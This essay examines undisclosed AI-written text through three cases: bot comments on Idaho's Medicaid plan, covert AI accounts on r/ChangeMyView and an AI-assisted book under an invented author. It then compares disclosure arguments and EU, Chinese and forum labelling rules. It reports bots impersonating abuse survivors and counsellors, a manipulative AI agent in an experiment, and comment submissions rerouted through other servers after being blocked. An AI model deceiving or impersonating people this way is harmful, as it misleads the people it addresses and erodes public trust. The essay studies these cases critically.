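That reviewer had clearly noticed the machine text and was angry about it, but exposure worked as its defenders hope only if the reviewer then judged later books more carefully, whether a machine or a person wrote them. We can't tell from the reviews or the sales data, because Dibia did not follow reviewers from one book to another, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had daily totals for each novel, with no information about who bought it. Following the same customers for several years might not settle the question either, since the people who spot AI text may have been careful readers all along. A buyer who was fooled by one gardening guide might start checking that authors exist, or might give up on gardening books, and the two would look the same in the existing data.

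## Deceptions meant to teach or test the public

Amazon customers who suspect that AI wrote a book rarely find out whether they were right. In three cases between 2019 and 2025, someone deliberately hid AI's role in a text, and that role later became public. These cases are a better guide to how readers treat undisclosed AI text than the books Tim Boucher published alongside his Lost Art of Reading Project, which carried disclaimers.

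### Comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

In 2019 Idaho asked the US government to let it add work requirements to Medicaid. The federal agency that decides such requests must invite public comments, which it collected on a website. Over four days that October, Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, used a program to submit 1,001 machine-written comments. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received.

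As Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, he trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on comments about similar plans in other states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model generated about 179,000 comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the ones he considered coherent and relevant. Many raised real problems with the plan, but some described invented experiences, such as 35 years as a social worker.

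No official seems to have noticed. After Weiss had submitted 897 comments from his laptop, something began blocking its requests, so he sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. On the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew all the comments, each of which he had ended with a short code so that officials could find it.

Weiss also tested whether people could tell his comments from the others. He first showed 198 people six comments, three of which were obviously machine-written because they were irrelevant or incoherent. His results include only the 108 people who judged at least five correctly. Each of them then judged 20 more comments, drawn from those that he and others had submitted. They were right 49.6% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They thought a person had written 69% of the machine-written comments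 and 67% of the rest. Everyone who saw a comment by a supposed "physician and health educator" thought a person had written it, while more than half of those who saw the genuine comment "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL" thought a bot had.

All 108 participants had just shown that they could recognise clumsy machine text, but this did not help them recognise the fluent kind. This counts against the idea that obvious examples teach readers to catch the rest. Weiss had picked the best comments by hand, and participants spent only about 13 seconds on each, which made the test harder. But today's models write far better than GPT-2, and their output does not need to be hand-picked.

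He did not measure whether anyone became more sceptical after learning the truth. He was mainly trying to reach officials, and told the Harvard Gazette (*Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*, 2020) that he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies. The project received little attention at the time, according to WIRED (2021).

General distrust would have been little use to the agency, because it has a legal duty to consider every relevant comment. Weiss therefore recommended technical checks, such as the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Officials already had a warning from 2017, when another agency received 22 million comments on internet regulation. Most came from programs that used the much cruder method of swapping synonyms in a template, and at least ten were under the name Elvis Presley. Two years later, the Medicaid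 website still accepted nearly 900 comments from one laptop.

### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, who have stayed anonymous, ran AI accounts that joined these debates without disclosing that they were AI. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

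The researchers summarised their results in *Can AI Change Your View?*. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Replies that used only the post earned a delta 17% of the time. Replies that also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history, earned a delta 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained on successful comments in the forum earned a delta 9% of the time. The rate for human replies was about 3%.

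The AI replies were probably more persuasive than the average human reply, but it is uncertain by how much. The researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because those posts later disappeared, and they do not say whether they filtered the human replies the same way. Only 7.7% of the bots' 1,783 comments earned a delta. The gap between 17% and 18% could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that profiling people made the bots more persuasive.

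The researchers report that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but some may have had doubts and kept quiet. The forum's rules seem to discourage members from accusing one another of being bots, since the moderators later had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop people discussing the fake accounts. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, for its article *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment, although it did not know that they belonged to researchers.

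The bots often claimed experiences that no language model could have had. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They used a language model to classify the text and checked samples of its classifications. The bots claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of the comments.

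Jaidka and Ahmed also found that nearly all the comments appealed to some authority, such as a study, a law or personal experience, whereas earlier research on the forum found no such appeal in most human replies. An attentive reader might have noticed this pattern, but only across many comments, because a single reply that cites a study looks like one from a well-prepared person.

### Disclosure and its effect on trust

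The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its response and told members on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that a person had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but thought the subject important enough to justify doing so. They also argued that their results showed why platforms need better ways to detect bots. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

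The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and called the forum "a decidedly human space". They said nobody had learned anything new from the experiment, because OpenAI had already tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. They feared that publication would encourage other researchers to do the same. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised again, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data.

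Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the experiment's effect on the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, she asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader commented that if AI replies became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". Another thought members' trust had been misplaced to begin with.

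Becoming unpersuadable is a clear case of general distrust. The experiment alone gave members little reason to become that distrustful, since its bots left only about one comment per discussion. *I understand your perspective* (2026) used an archive of 13,504 social and political posts from the forum, which had drawn about 64 comments each. If the experiment's discussions were similar, its bots wrote fewer than 2% of the comments. But the reveal also showed how easily others could do the same, and members had no way of knowing how many already had.

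No published study seems to have measured whether members' trust or judgement changed afterwards. Jaidka and Ahmed examined what the bots wrote. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) found that informal awards did not make Reddit users put in more effort, although an earlier experiment had found that they did. The researchers suggest that simple ways of manipulating people may have stopped working. But the earlier experiment had larger groups, and Reddit had since changed its award system, so growing suspicion of bots is only one possible reason for the different results.

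People in other communities expect a similar loss of trust. In *PeerPen* (2026), researchers interviewed people about an AI writing tool for an online mental health forum. Participants thought that once such a tool was widely available, members would start to doubt human-written replies. These are predictions, but they match what researchers saw with Airbnb profiles, where suspicion of AI lowered trust in human writers.

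Marketplace reports in *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) that Reddit has responded by trying harder to verify that its users are human. This could protect members from some bots even if they don't get better at spotting them.

### The invented philosopher

In January 2025 the Italian publisher Tlon released *Ipnocrazia*, or *Hypnocracy*, a book about how Donald Trump, Elon Musk and digital media hold power by shaping people's perceptions. The cover named the author as Jianwei Xun, supposedly a Hong Kong-born philosopher living in Berlin. Xun did not exist, and Andrea Colamedici, Tlon's co-founder and the book's supposed translator, had produced the book with ChatGPT and Claude.

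The book needed three reprints in a month, and the French newspaper Le Figaro interviewed Xun, according to El Cronista's *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*. In an admiring review, *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, Felice Cimatti (2025) welcomed Xun as a thinker who was not terrified of AI. Speakers at a conference in Cannes discussed hypnocracy, and El País published an article that drew on the book.

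Sabina Minardi of the Italian magazine L'Espresso had some doubts about the writing and tried several times to interview the author without success, as EFE reports in *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025). She then discovered that Colamedici had invented him, and L'Espresso published the story in early April. El País withdrew its article, as Raúl Limón (2025) explains in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*.

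Minardi's success supports the advice to check sources. But few readers would ask a philosopher for an interview, and even this check can fail, since Le Figaro had got one.

Colamedici later said he had wanted to raise awareness and help readers understand AI. *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (2026), an article in the journal Filozofia, describes the book as a planned demonstration of its own thesis, that people can no longer rely on stories or on the names attached to them. After L'Espresso's report, Xun's website called the exposure a "genuine philosophical event" but did not mention the magazine. Even if Colamedici had always intended to tell readers the truth, they learned it when a journalist reported it.

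Critics objected to the invented author as well as the use of AI. In *Jianwei Xun*, a post on the blog Language Log, Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, called the scheme "preposterous and diabolical" and asked who was responsible for the book's claims and their effects. Some commenters replied that Xun was only a pseudonym, like Mark Twain. Another distinguished hiding a name from inventing an identity, and was uneasy that Colamedici had chosen an identity from a minority. The distinction seems the better argument, because the invented biography gave readers a reason to trust the book by saying that Xun had spent years advising global institutions on strategic narratives.

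Colamedici also had defenders. Emilio Carelli, the director of the magazine that exposed him, asked whether it mattered that AI had helped to write the book if its ideas had started a serious debate. MOW's *Truffa o genialata* argued that Colamedici had written the book himself and that AI had only helped. If so, *Hypnocracy* was not machine-written in the usual sense, and even an expert at spotting AI prose might have noticed little. Readers would have been fooled by an invented author, which publishers could create long before language models existed.

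Readers drew different lessons from the affair. Terzogiornale, an Italian news site, took it as an example of how readily people trust a text that is presented credibly online, which is close to what Colamedici says he wanted to teach. Heidi Rae Cooley's *Authored Intelligence* (2025) concluded that people were more disturbed by the thought of AI taking over authorship than by the manipulation the book was about.

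Two comments on Language Log show how revealing a deception can mislead people. One reader decided that much of contemporary philosophy and sociology is empty verbiage, which is a reason to distrust both fields. Another said that every AI text longer than a few phrases "smells" machine-made, and wondered how the translators had missed it. This reader had become more confident that AI writing is easy to recognise, even though reviewers, journalists and academics had just missed it too.

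### A late disclosure

The table compares how long each deception lasted and what anyone measured.

| Case | Time before the truth came out | Who revealed it | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho comments | 9 days | Weiss, to the agency | Whether people could recognise the comments |
| r/ChangeMyView | 5 to 6 months | The researchers, to the moderators, who told members | Whether posters awarded a delta |
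| *Hypnocracy* | 11 weeks | L'Espresso | Nothing |

Nobody measured scepticism before and after any of the reveals, so these cases can't show that deception made readers more discerning. Very few readers grew suspicious while the deception lasted. Forum members awarded deltas, and reviewers praised Xun. Anything they learned about AI came when someone later told them what they had read, so the reveal was an ordinary disclosure made after they had formed their opinions.

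The Decoder remarked that if the Zurich researchers had wanted to make the public aware of AI's power to manipulate, they had probably succeeded. But that awareness came from the moderators' post and the news coverage. An experiment with consenting participants could have provided the same warning, though it would probably have attracted less attention without the scandal.

Telling people about a deception afterwards seems to work less well than telling them at the time. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants took advice from a manipulative AI agent, some of them using an interface that exposed its tactics. The researchers then told everyone the agent's real aim. People who had not used the interface still rated the agent's advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations higher than those who had, so they evidently discounted it less.

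General trust in AI also fell in both groups during the study. This may have been sensible, since both groups had just met a manipulative agent. But the researchers asked about trust in AI, not in people or the news, so we can't tell from this result whether a reveal would make readers doubt human writers.

Readers also need to be able to reread the text to learn from a reveal. The r/ChangeMyView moderators listed 13 of the accounts and left the accounts' comments up so that members could reread them in context. Members could have compared what they had believed with what was true, much as the expert readers of AI text learned from examples whose origin they knew, but Reddit then deleted the comments. An archive survives and is useful to researchers, but few of the people who argued with the bots are likely to study it.

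### Whether consent and debriefing would be enough

Hiding AI authorship is easier to defend in a test than in a lesson. Researchers studying how people respond to undisclosed bots can't announce which accounts are bots. Teachers don't have that justification, because readers learn nothing about AI until they're told that AI wrote the text. Even if being fooled makes the lesson more memorable, readers can be given that experience openly, as in the Süddeutsche Zeitung's picture quiz.

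Researchers can also avoid deceiving people by using archived posts, as OpenAI did. *I understand your perspective* took old posts from r/ChangeMyView, added a request to change the writer's view and studied the replies that AI models produced. Nobody was misled, but the original posters never saw the replies, so they could not say whether their minds had been changed. The moderators were therefore too quick to say that the Zurich experiment could add nothing. Its subjects were unpaid people in a real debate, although its loose comparison with human replies made its findings less valuable.

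*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes a more open field experiment, in which researchers posted replies on Reddit from accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots. The replies themselves didn't mention this, and the researchers admit that some people may not have realised they were talking to a bot. Disclosing machine authorship where most people never see it is only slightly more respectful to a forum's members than not disclosing it at all.

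One Retraction Watch reader suggested a better form of consent, based on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok. Citizens can agree to let their government keep war plans secret without knowing the plans. Researchers could similarly ask a forum's members whether they would accept some undisclosed bots at an unspecified time. This would address much of the objection to deception, because members would have agreed to be deceived.

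Asking would have the drawback of forewarning everyone. Like Zhu and Molnar's participants, forum members might think less of one another once they knew that a machine could have written any message, and the bots might persuade fewer people. The result would still be useful, because it would show how well people can resist bots when they know bots are around.

The forum could also say no, as the moderators say they would have done. Another Retraction Watch reader argued that researchers can do without consent if the benefit to society is large enough and asking would ruin the study. Some research ethics committees may accept this, but the Zurich committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers didn't follow it. The moderators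 also say the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without asking the committee.

A proper debriefing would have improved the experiment, whatever one thinks about consent. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment, but Emiliano De Cristofaro (2025), a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside, objected that participants had no meaningful debriefing or right to withdraw. Anyone who changed their mind because of an invented rape survivor needed to be told that the survivor did not exist and, ideally, which other claims were false. McGuire's results suggest that a debriefing without those details would do little to restore people's original beliefs.

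Researchers can check whether a debriefing works. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured participants' belief in a conspiracy theory before they talked to an AI, straight afterwards and again after a debriefing. None of the three public deceptions included a check like this. Checking a book's readers would be difficult because a publisher doesn't know who they are, but Colamedici could at least have disclosed the deception in an afterword, so that everyone who finished the book learned of it, whether or not they followed the Italian press.

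Consent and debriefing protect participants, but a deception can also harm others. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research said that the Zurich team had also wronged the marginalised groups its bots impersonated, the forum as a whole and other researchers, who depend on public trust. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly suggest that researchers consult communities as well as individuals, and that guidelines ban bots from impersonating people in forums for debate. Such a ban would still let researchers study whether AI arguments persuade people, but it would stop them from studying whether invented testimony does.

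Weiss's project shows how much the design of a deception matters. He didn't ask the agency's permission either, and his program also invented personal experiences. But he consulted Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, about the ethics, and he marked every comment and withdrew them all before officials could act on them. He opposed criminal penalties for submitting comments by bot, partly because they would stop researchers from exposing the problem. That argument is more convincing for his project than for the other two, because he could undo nearly everything within days.

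## The case for disclosure, the objections and the rules

Max Weiss and the Zurich researchers hid AI's role because they were running a test, an excuse ordinary publishers don't have. People who want publishers to disclose AI use usually argue that readers are entitled to choose what they read, that readers need to know whether anyone vouches for a text, that somebody has to answer for its errors, or that human writers suffer when nobody can tell their work from a machine's. These arguments don't all support the same rule, and the one about errors may not require an AI label.

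### The right to choose what to read

A reader may want a column that another person thought through and wrote, even if an AI-written one would be just as good. Similarly, a shopper can prefer free-range eggs even if they taste the same as other eggs, but can act on that preference only if the box is labelled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* similarly justify the EU's rules on the grounds that people who know AI produced something can make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust it.

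The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. Just over half had little or no confidence that they could tell. The question covered all three media, so some people may have been thinking mainly of fake videos.

A 2024 Reuters Institute survey asked specifically about news, in six countries including Britain, Japan and the United States. Nearly half of respondents thought that news organisations should disclose using AI to write an article, and about a third thought they should disclose using it to correct spelling and grammar. Only about one in twenty thought that none of the listed uses needed disclosure. Support for some disclosure is therefore broad, but people agree much less about which uses require it.

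A publisher could answer that it doesn't have to tell readers something just because they want to know it. Readers might like to know a columnist's salary, or how much an editor rewrote, and politicians have long signed articles that their staff wrote. Readers also rate identical text lower when it has an AI label, so the publisher could add that disclosure invites prejudice against good work.

The comparison with politicians is weaker than it looks, because people expect politicians to have speechwriters. Zhu and Molnar's experiments suggest that people don't yet expect writers to use AI, so a publisher who doesn't disclose it can predict that most readers will be misled. This reason for disclosure will weaken if people come to expect AI help. The complaint about prejudice is fairer, but it's a reason to describe AI's role precisely rather than hide it. Experiments have had mixed results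 on whether precise labels reduce the penalty.

### Whether anyone vouches for the text

In March 2026, LessWrong, a forum for long essays about reasoning and AI, based its rules on a different idea, that machine-written text is not testimony. Testimony means telling people something on your own authority. The announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, draws on an earlier essay that makes this argument. According to the essay, readers care about the mind behind the words as well as the words, and a language model's text has no such mind behind it. On this view, anyone who posts the text as their own misleads readers, even if every sentence is true.

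The moderators think their rule applies whenever someone or something other than the author produced the words, whether or not language models have minds. They compare this to plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't confident.

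Suppose a biologist writes in a post that a result surprised her. Other biologists will infer that an expert expected something else, which may affect how they interpret the result. If a chatbot added the remark while tidying her draft, they now believe something false about her, even though the post describes the experiment correctly, and a fact-checker would have no way to catch the mistake.

One moderator cared less about false statements of this kind than about whether writers implicitly vouch for their text. People who take the trouble to write a sentence usually think it is worth reading. With a model, an author can add another paragraph with almost no effort, so readers can no longer assume that anyone thought it was worth reading.

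Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who posts on the forum, objected that the rule treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought the rule would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output, and he expected readers to take the label as a sign of slop. He suggested letting authors declare instead that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. If testimony is what matters, an author who has checked and endorsed every sentence seems to have given it.

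The moderators replied that they didn't trust people to judge this correctly. Models change qualifiers and vocabulary in ways that alter the meaning, and authors often don't notice. In their experience, even well-regarded users made this mistake too often. The moderators gave no figures, but the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues offers some support. Most participants left the AI's version of their opinion unedited, even though it made them seem more extreme.

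Even so, the moderators agreed that Nanda's posts needed no label, and offered to consider similar requests from other authors before publication. This concession implies that readers mainly need to know when nobody fully vouches for a text, and that AI wording is only a sign that this may be so.

### Somebody to answer for errors

A language model has no job or reputation to lose if it invents a quotation, as a reporter does. Victor Mair asked who was responsible for the claims in *Hypnocracy*, and the same question applies to a false statistic in an unlabelled machine-written article.

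But a label doesn't make anyone responsible. A newspaper is answerable for what it prints, whether a reporter or a chatbot wrote it, and anyone wronged by an article needs the name and address of a person who can correct it. A label could make matters worse if the publisher treats it as a disclaimer and blames the machine for mistakes an editor should have caught.

Knowing the origin of a text can still help people find its errors. Because models invent plausible quotations and sources, a reader of machine-written news might sensibly check those first. An editor who finds an invented quotation in one article would also benefit from knowing which other articles came from the same model, but a newspaper could keep a private record of that. The need for accountability is a strong reason to require that a person be responsible for the text, but a weaker reason to require a public label.

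### Fairness to human writers

Reliable labels would restore the trust human writers lose when readers can't tell their work from a machine's. They would also help a novelist who spent two years on a book find readers who care about that.

Labels separate human from machine writing only if people who use AI apply them. Disclosing AI use loses these writers some of their readers' trust, and they can pass as human if they don't disclose it. A label that only honest people use may therefore move the unfairness from human writers to honest users of AI. Enforcing the rule with detectors would also lead to false accusations. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand on a site with a million human posts.

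One commenter on LessWrong suggested labelling the human-written sections instead. This would feel more like a choice than a punishment, and it would make sense if most writing came to involve AI. But anyone can type "written by a human" above a chatbot's essay. The label would help honest writers only if somebody checked it, for example by looking at earlier drafts, though a model can produce those too.

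The fairness argument is right about the harm, but it supports a label only if enough people who use AI label their text or a reliable check exists. Whether they would do so voluntarily depends on their incentives.

### Whether origin matters once you have read the text

A more radical objection is that a reader who has finished a text no longer needs to know where it came from. The facts and reasoning are on the page, and their quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made a similar point in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*.

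In terms of probability, let T be the claim that a text's conclusion is true, E everything in the text that the reader has been able to assess, and O its origin. The objection is that

P(T | E, O) = P(T | E)

so that learning O leaves the reader's estimate unchanged. This holds when E contains everything relevant. A proof that a computer program has verified is equally sound whoever wrote it.

Few columns are like this, because readers take most of the facts on trust. Suppose a column makes ten factual claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong if a person wrote the column and a 4% chance if a machine did. These rates are invented, and errors are assumed to be independent. The table shows the chance that all ten claims are true after a reader has checked some of them and found no mistakes.

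| Claims checked | Human-written column | Machine-written column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 66% |
| 4 | 94% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Whether a person or an AI wrote a text doesn't matter to a reader who checks every claim, but most people check nothing. For them it matters considerably, unless AI and human writing have the same error rate. Even careful checking doesn't reveal what a writer left out, such as three studies that found the opposite. People omit evidence too, so a reader may learn more about the risk of omissions from the publisher's purpose than from an AI label.

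Probably few participants in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues looked up the messages' sources, so some who disregarded the AI label may have ignored a useful warning. Links to sources would often help readers more than a label would, if readers click them.

The objection also doesn't help people who are still deciding whether to read the text. A long post may look thoughtful but contain only two or three ideas, and readers find this out only after spending time on it, so a label belongs at the top.

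### Why writers stay silent

Economists have a standard argument that voluntary disclosure should often work, but only when sellers can prove what they say. Sellers of the best goods reveal their quality, so buyers assume that everyone who stays silent is selling something worse. The next-best sellers then have a reason to reveal theirs, and so on, until buyers assume that anyone still silent is selling the worst goods. A person who wrote every word of an article usually can't prove it, so readers don't know whether an unlabelled article comes from an honest writer or from someone hiding their use of AI.

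*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires creators to disclose AI use but detects only some of those who don't. The paper is about images, audio and video, but the incentives are much the same for text. If a creator discloses AI use, viewers value the work at a fraction f of what it would otherwise be worth. If the creator doesn't disclose it and the platform finds out, viewers apply the same discount and a further discount k for the deception. If nobody finds out, the work keeps its full value.

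Let v be the full value of the work and β the chance that the platform detects AI use. Leaving aside the platform's commission and the cost of making the work, which are the same either way, the creator compares

disclosure: fv

silence: βfkv + (1 − β)v

Silence pays better whenever f is below (1 − β) / (1 − βk).

Suppose an article is worth 100 to its writer if readers believe a person wrote it. Suppose also that readers value labelled work at 70% of its full worth (f = 0.7), and that getting caught reduces what remains by another 20% (k = 0.8). A writer who discloses gets 70. A writer who doesn't gets 56 if caught and 100 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the extra penalty for getting caught that would make disclosure equally attractive.

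| Chance of detection | Expected value of silence | Value of disclosure | Better choice | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.6 | 70 | Silence | 256 |
| 60% | 73.6 | 70 | Silence | 6 |
| 90% | 60.4 | 70 | Disclosure | None |

The writer does better by staying silent unless the chance of detection is above about 68%. Wu and colleagues use a detection rate of 60% in their illustrations and assume throughout that it is above 50%. The row for a 10% detection rate falls outside that assumption but may be closer to the truth for a written column that no one runs through a detector. At that rate, the penalty would have to be more than twice the value of the column to make disclosure the better choice.

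The writer's best choice also depends on how much readers value labelled work. If they valued it at 84% of its full worth, the writer would do better by disclosing even at a detection rate of 60%, getting 84 instead of 80.3. At that detection rate, disclosing and not disclosing give the same result when readers value labelled work at about 77% of its full worth.

The model leaves out suspicion, because its viewers take undetected AI work at full value. If readers instead discounted all unlabelled text by 10% because they suspected that some of it was machine-written, the value of silence in the 60% row would fall to 69.6, and the writer would then be slightly better off disclosing. Greater suspicion could therefore encourage disclosure, but it would also harm human writers, since the same discount would apply to their unlabelled work.

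Platforms may not want to catch every creator who hides AI use either. In the model, once AI work is valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit, because more of the best work gets a label that puts viewers off. When AI work is better still, the platform does best by dropping the penalty. Wu and colleagues find that a platform gains by requiring disclosure only when the quality of AI work and the savings from using AI are both moderate. The requirement always lowers creators' total profit.

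These results come from a model and include no data on how real creators behave. The model also assumes that human creators can clear their names without effort or expense after a false accusation, which makes detection look fairer than it is. Still, its main prediction resembles what happened on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to do good. The forum first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless notices. Others posted low-effort machine text beneath a claim that they had substantially edited it and stood by it. The moderators did not say how often either happened, but in July 2026 they stopped relying on authors' own statements.

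### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, covers text in its fourth paragraph. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate a text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. This does not apply if the law authorises the use for fighting crime, or if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

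The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed part of Article 50 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but gave publishers no extra time to label text. The delay applied to a separate duty, which requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output so that software can detect it. Companies whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

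In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) interprets "informing the public" to include communicating opinions as well as facts, so the rule covers a newspaper column on politics. Matters of public interest range from public health to cultural developments that people might debate. The label must be clear to readers without special tools, and publishers can't hide it in their terms of use. They don't have to label texts published before 2 August, but they must label an older machine-written text if they publish it after that date.

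The exception applies only if a reviewer with relevant knowledge of the subject deliberately examines the substance of the text, and at a minimum checks the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or an editor's quick approval doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to rework the text substantially after the editor has signed it off. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

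Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Publishers who want more certainty about how to comply can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. It gives practical advice on labels, including an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Signing helps a publisher demonstrate compliance, but the Omnibus makes clear that it creates no legal presumption of compliance.

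The rule leaves out a lot of machine-written text. It doesn't apply to private messages, such as the emails from Alex in Zhu and Molnar's experiments. It also doesn't apply to fantasy novels, so many of the self-published books on Amazon would need no label. People who post machine-written political opinions in a purely personal capacity are outside the AI Act altogether, unless they regularly earn money from doing so. By contrast, the European Commission gives an unreviewed, self-published AI book about climate change as an example of a text that doesn't qualify for the exception.

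In effect, Europe's label marks unreviewed text more than machine-written text. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent errors, because a careful check matters more to accuracy than who wrote the first draft. If publishers obey the rule, readers will usually be right to infer from a missing label that someone is responsible for a news article. But they are probably more likely to infer that a person wrote it, which may be wrong.

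### China's labelling measures

China's rules focus on whether AI produced the content. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require a label that readers can see, such as a notice at the beginning or end of a text, and a hidden label in the file's metadata, which records where the content came from. Users who publish AI content online must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

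Platforms must also check what people upload. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform tells readers so. If it doesn't but the user declares that AI generated the content, the platform says it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it can label the file as suspected AI-generated content. These three labels are more informative than a single one because they show readers how strong the evidence is. They may not help readers judge accuracy, however. In Lin and Zhang's Chinese experiment, a notice that AI had been detected made readers worse at telling correct posts from false ones.

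The measures have no exception like Europe's for text that an editor has reviewed. Their weakness is enforcement. Text copied from a chatbot into a post loses the file's metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or on its own detector. An AI service can also supply content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months, which might help an investigator but isn't visible to readers.

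### Rules on two forums

LessWrong's rule is the strictest about wording. Authors must put AI output in a separate block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains only AI output. AI output includes text that a model wrote alone, human text that a model substantially revised, and machine text that a human revised. Authors can still use AI for light edits or research without a label if they write the results in their own words. Software rejects posts that score too highly on the forum's AI detector, and the moderators extended this check from new users to established ones.

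The moderators decline to define "substantially" and say they will know it when they see it. In discussion with Nanda, they put the line somewhere between changing scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. This vagueness lets them treat careful authors sensibly, but it makes the rule hard to predict. The rule also doesn't cover a post whose whole argument came from a chatbot if the author retold it in their own words. Such a post may still count as testimony if the author now believes the argument, but readers would probably overestimate how much thought the author put into it.

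The Effective Altruism Forum now runs posts through Pangram, the same detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers. Depending on its score, a post gets no label or is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label before they publish and can dispute it. The moderators set the thresholds so that posts with a small amount of AI writing go unlabelled. They want readers to decide for themselves, so the label depends only on the detected wording, regardless of how carefully the author has checked the post.

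This removes the main problem in the model by Wu and colleagues, which is that writers can choose whether to disclose their use of AI. But it makes the forum dependent on one company's software, and an author who disguises machine text well enough gets no label. Readers who know the forum checks every post may trust this author more than they would if there were no labels.

### Opinion pieces edited by a person

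The four rules differ most over a common kind of text, an opinion piece that AI drafted and a person then edited.

| Rule | AI-drafted opinion piece, edited by a person | Other machine-written text it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No label needed after proper review, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Fiction, private messages, purely personal posts |
| China | Label needed, but hard to enforce | Pasted text that nobody declares or detects |
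| LessWrong | Label needed unless the moderators agree otherwise | AI's ideas in the author's own words |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Label only if the detector's score is high enough | Small amounts of AI text, well-disguised text |

Europe's exception matters most here, because newspapers normally edit the guest columns they publish. A European newspaper that properly reviewed a partly AI-written column like those in the American audit could publish it without telling readers about the AI.

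An editor's review is less useful for opinion than for news. An editor can confirm an unemployment figure in a senator's column, but can't easily check whether the senator holds the view as strongly as the column suggests, or would have thought of the argument without a chatbot. Readers want the column partly to learn what the senator thinks. The European exception therefore gives them someone to hold responsible for errors, but doesn't help them judge how well the column reflects the senator's opinions.

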